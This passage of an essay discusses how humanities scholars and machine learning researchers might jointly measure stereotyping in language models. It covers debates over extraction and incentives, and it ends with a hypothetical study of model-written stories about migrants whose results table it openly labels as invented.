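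The journal held an online forum that April. Andrew Piper, one of the scholars Da had criticised, welcomed the attempt to replicate published work but objected that a few selected studies could not represent a whole field. Lauren Klein argued for a broader idea of rigour than Da's. Ted Underwood and Leif Weatherby published longer responses in the journal in 2020, and Da replied to both.

The dispute ended with neither side conceding, and scholars went on publishing computational work. In 2022 Underwood and colleagues wrote that there was no longer much question that computation could produce knowledge about culture. Their examples included an estimate of how many medieval books are missing from libraries, and a study of how the meanings of "freedom" and "justice" changed in abolitionist newspapers. But Underwood and one of his co-authors, Richard Jean So, were among the scholars Da had criticised,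 so this is one side's account. In the same essay, Underwood and colleagues acknowledged that literary critics still agreed little about what computational methods are good for.

Da's dilemma is a good test for joint work on bias, which should also produce results that are new and that hold up under reasonable changes of method. However, obvious results are more useful in this field than in literary history. Nearly everyone expects language models to stereotype, but developers still need to know how much, about whom, and whether the latest version is better.

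### The charge of extraction

Klein and colleagues, eight scholars at American universities, support closer cooperation but warn that computer scientists may take the humanities' ideas and leave the humanities behind. Their paper, which ends with this warning, makes eight claims about generative AI. The first three concern meaning, culture and representativeness. The other five are that bigger models are not always better, that training texts are not interchangeable, that openness is not an easy fix, that the cost of computing gives corporations control of research, and that the idea of a universal intelligence rests on a narrow view of human beings.

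The claim about size is practical. Larger models have kept improving at most tasks, but a historian studying nineteenth-century prejudice has good reason to prefer a small model trained only on texts from the period. The claim about corporations is part of an argument against capitalism that many readers will reject while accepting the rest.

The discussion of openness relates most closely to the charge of extraction. Fan fiction writers publish on the open web but expect their work to stay within a small community, and researchers can collect it without their knowledge. By contrast, the New Zealand organisation Te Hiku Media has a licence that keeps its language model and training data under Māori control.

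Klein and colleagues see a similar risk in the use of ideas. They compare it to what the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò calls "elite capture", in which powerful people praise a group's contributions while taking control of the resources behind them. For example, a computer scientist might cite Hall, win a grant to measure stereotypes and hire only engineers. Klein and colleagues want humanities scholars to join a project at the start, receive credit as co-authors and have the grant cover their time, students and staff. They also want these scholars among the leaders of any new initiative that claims to deal with history or culture.

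One can reply to the charge of extraction that nobody owns an idea. Cheng and colleagues used a linguist's concept and a political scientist's formula, and this did not make their study less valid. The charge is about fairness and who will produce the next generation of theories, so a study can be extractive and still be correct. But extraction can also affect a study's quality, because a team that knows Hall only from a citation is less likely to notice that it has not tested one of his theory's predictions.

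### Venues, incentives and courses

The main conference on these subjects is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Klein and colleagues cite a 2022 retrospective that classed 11 per cent of FAccT papers as philosophy. No other humanities discipline was prominent enough to have its own category. Others may still have been present, and the figure predates the public release of ChatGPT, but it suggests that philosophy has been much easier to bring into the field than history or literature.

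According to Klein and colleagues, analytic philosophers tend to generalise or to isolate one variable, which suits engineers, while most other humanities scholars begin with particular cases. The speech act taxonomy fits this pattern. Austin, a philosopher, sorted utterances into types, so his theory was already close to a coding scheme. Saidiya Hartman's essay on two girls who died aboard a slave ship would be far harder to turn into one.

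Humanities scholars founded the journal *Critical AI*, and the journal *Representations* published a special group of essays on AI in 2026, but Klein and colleagues complain that people outside the humanities rarely read or cite such work. Career incentives make this worse because a literature department typically rewards single-author books, while computer scientists need frequent conference papers with many authors. A joint paper may therefore do little for the literary scholar's career. Klein and colleagues add that humanities researchers teach more, earn less and receive far less institutional funding.

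Teaching is one way to narrow the gap. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025) describes a seminar for students of computer science and computational linguistics. For each concept, such as bias or stereotypes, students read one critical paper and use it to examine three recent technical ones. They can also write a report that redesigns one of the studies to answer the criticism. By the end of term, some students were bringing up arguments from work not on the reading list. The seminar depends on detailed feedback from one teacher, and Gautam says it does not scale in its present form.

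Larger programmes have had mixed results. In 2014, Stanford University began offering joint majors in computer science and humanities subjects, but it closed them to new students five years later. More encouragingly, Klein and colleagues report that some schools of information have begun to hire people with humanities doctorates.

### Different aims

Engineers usually measure bias in order to reduce it, whereas a historian may want to preserve and explain it. Some critics oppose the technology itself. In *Putting Humanities in the Loop*, an August 2026 interview from University of California Press, the literary scholar Lauren Goodlad describes "AI" as a marketing label for resource-hungry statistical models. She accepts that finding patterns in carefully chosen data can help with specific problems, such as drug development, but objects to the rush to put chatbots into workplaces and classrooms.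 Someone with these views might not want to help a company make its chatbot less offensive and therefore easier to sell.

People with different aims can still share a measurement. A developer, a historian and a campaigner all need reliable findings on whether a model demeans a group. Their disagreement matters most when somebody acts on the result. Wallach and colleagues discuss this as *consequential validity*, which concerns what happens because of a measurement. If a company uses a score for demeaning text to block high-scoring answers, it may also block advice to a disabled user who wants to write about being insulted. Even a team that agrees on the score needs to decide, before the work begins, whether anyone may use it as a filter.

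### A joint study of stories about migrants

Suppose a team of critics and machine learning researchers wants to know whether language models write condescendingly about migrants. It can start from earlier research. *Generative AI and migration narratives* (2026) analyses 200 GPT-4o narratives about African migration to Spain and identifies four stock figures: the victim, the resilient migrant, the charity that saves people and the bureaucratic state. The tone is compassionate but paternalistic. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) describes similar stories by other models, in which a helpful white character rescues a minority character. The team takes from this work the claim that models write about migrants as people whose problems others solve.

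A much larger study shows how the choice of prompt can affect the answer. In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) examined 500,000 stories from five older models. Only 9,710 mentioned a character from outside the United States. The stories portrayed minoritised nationalities in subordinate roles over fifty times as often as in dominant ones. But the published example prompts ask for stories such as one about "an American doctor" who treats a patient. The powerful character is already American, so a foreign character would most likely be the patient, and this wording probably accounts for part of the ratio. The focus on the United States did persist in stories from GPT-4.1 nano when Nguyen and colleagues replaced "American" with other nationalities.

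The team therefore leaves the helper's nationality open. It asks a model for 600 short stories about a woman who moved to Madrid for work last year and whose landlord will not return her deposit. She comes from Seville in 200 stories, Sweden in 200 and Senegal in 200. The prompt has to say where she comes from, because a model may otherwise choose a place itself. *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers* (2024) reports that GPT-4o depicted refugee families as Middle Eastern in all ten tests. The woman moves for work so that the comparison also excludes flight from war. *WarBias* (2026), a benchmark of stereotypes about veterans and people displaced within their own country, includes the statement that such people "constantly depend on assistance", so displaced people can attract this stereotype even when they are not foreign.

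The three origins help distinguish prejudice against foreigners in general from prejudice against particular groups of foreigners. Justice Everywhere's *Xenophobic bias in Large Language Models* argues that people often confuse xenophobia with racial bias. In one of its examples, ChatGPT suggested lower-paid jobs to non-Western migrants than to Western migrants with the same experience. Both groups are foreign, so foreignness alone cannot explain the difference.

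The construct is *rescue*, and a story counts as a rescue story if someone other than the woman takes the step that recovers the money. Two people code a sample by hand. A language model codes the rest only if it agrees well with their coding, because *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions whether models make sound judges. All the results in the table are invented, and each figure is out of 200 stories.

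| Woman's origin | Rescued, first rule | Rescued, corrected rule | Has to earn her place (new stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seville | 50 (25%) | 46 (23%) | 2 (1%) |
| Sweden | 60 (30%) | 54 (27%) | 8 (4%) |
| Senegal | 120 (60%) | 84 (42%) | 60 (30%) |

The first count contradicts part of the theory. The difference between Sweden and Seville is small enough to be chance, so the model does not seem to treat all foreigners as helpless. But the gap between Senegal and Sweden is 30 points, with a margin of error of about nine. The claim about migrants therefore has to be limited to some migrants, and further comparisons would have to separate race from wealth and religion.

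Next, the critics read 40 of the rescue stories about the woman from Senegal. In 12 of them, she joins a tenants' association that wins back several members' deposits. The coders had followed the rule and counted the association as somebody else, but the critics point out that she is one of the people acting. Because of this reading, the team changes the rule and recodes all 600 stories, and the gap between Senegal and Sweden falls to 15 points.

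The critics also read stories in which she recovers the money herself. Many end by mentioning that she never missed a day's work, or that she is grateful to Spain, as if she had to earn her place there. This resembles a finding by Cheng and colleagues, who reported that "determined" and "worked hard" distinguished models' stories about marked groups. The team defines the new pattern and looks for it in 600 new stories, because a definition will fit the stories that inspired it. If the woman from Seville were described as hard-working and grateful just as often, the count would show that the critics had mistaken an ordinary happy ending for prejudice, but in the invented results she is almost never described that way.

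Finally, the team asks readers whether each story treats the woman with respect, without telling them the story's score. The readers include people who moved to Madrid from Senegal, people who moved there from Sweden, and people born in the city. The team should expect disagreement. When Mendelsohn and Budak asked people whether tweets contained metaphors, with about eight people judging each tweet, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two researchers using the same instructions had reached 0.67. Respect is probably harder to judge than metaphor, so the team reports each group's answers and reasons separately.

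Suppose the Senegalese readers object to the grateful endings but not to the rescues, and several explain that anyone in a dispute with a landlord would want a lawyer. Their judgment would invalidate the construct, because being helped is evidently different from being condescended to.

A theorist might answer that these readers have seen so many stories about helpless Africans that rescue now looks natural to them. Hall's work allows for this explanation, but the same explanation could excuse any failed prediction, so the team tests it. Half of a new group of Senegalese readers first read a story in which the woman wins her case alone, and the other half read an unrelated story. Everyone then judges the same rescue stories. If the first half objects to the rescue stories more often, the theorist's explanation has some support. If both halves judge them alike, the team should drop rescue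 from its definition of condescension and keep only the stories in which she has to earn her place.
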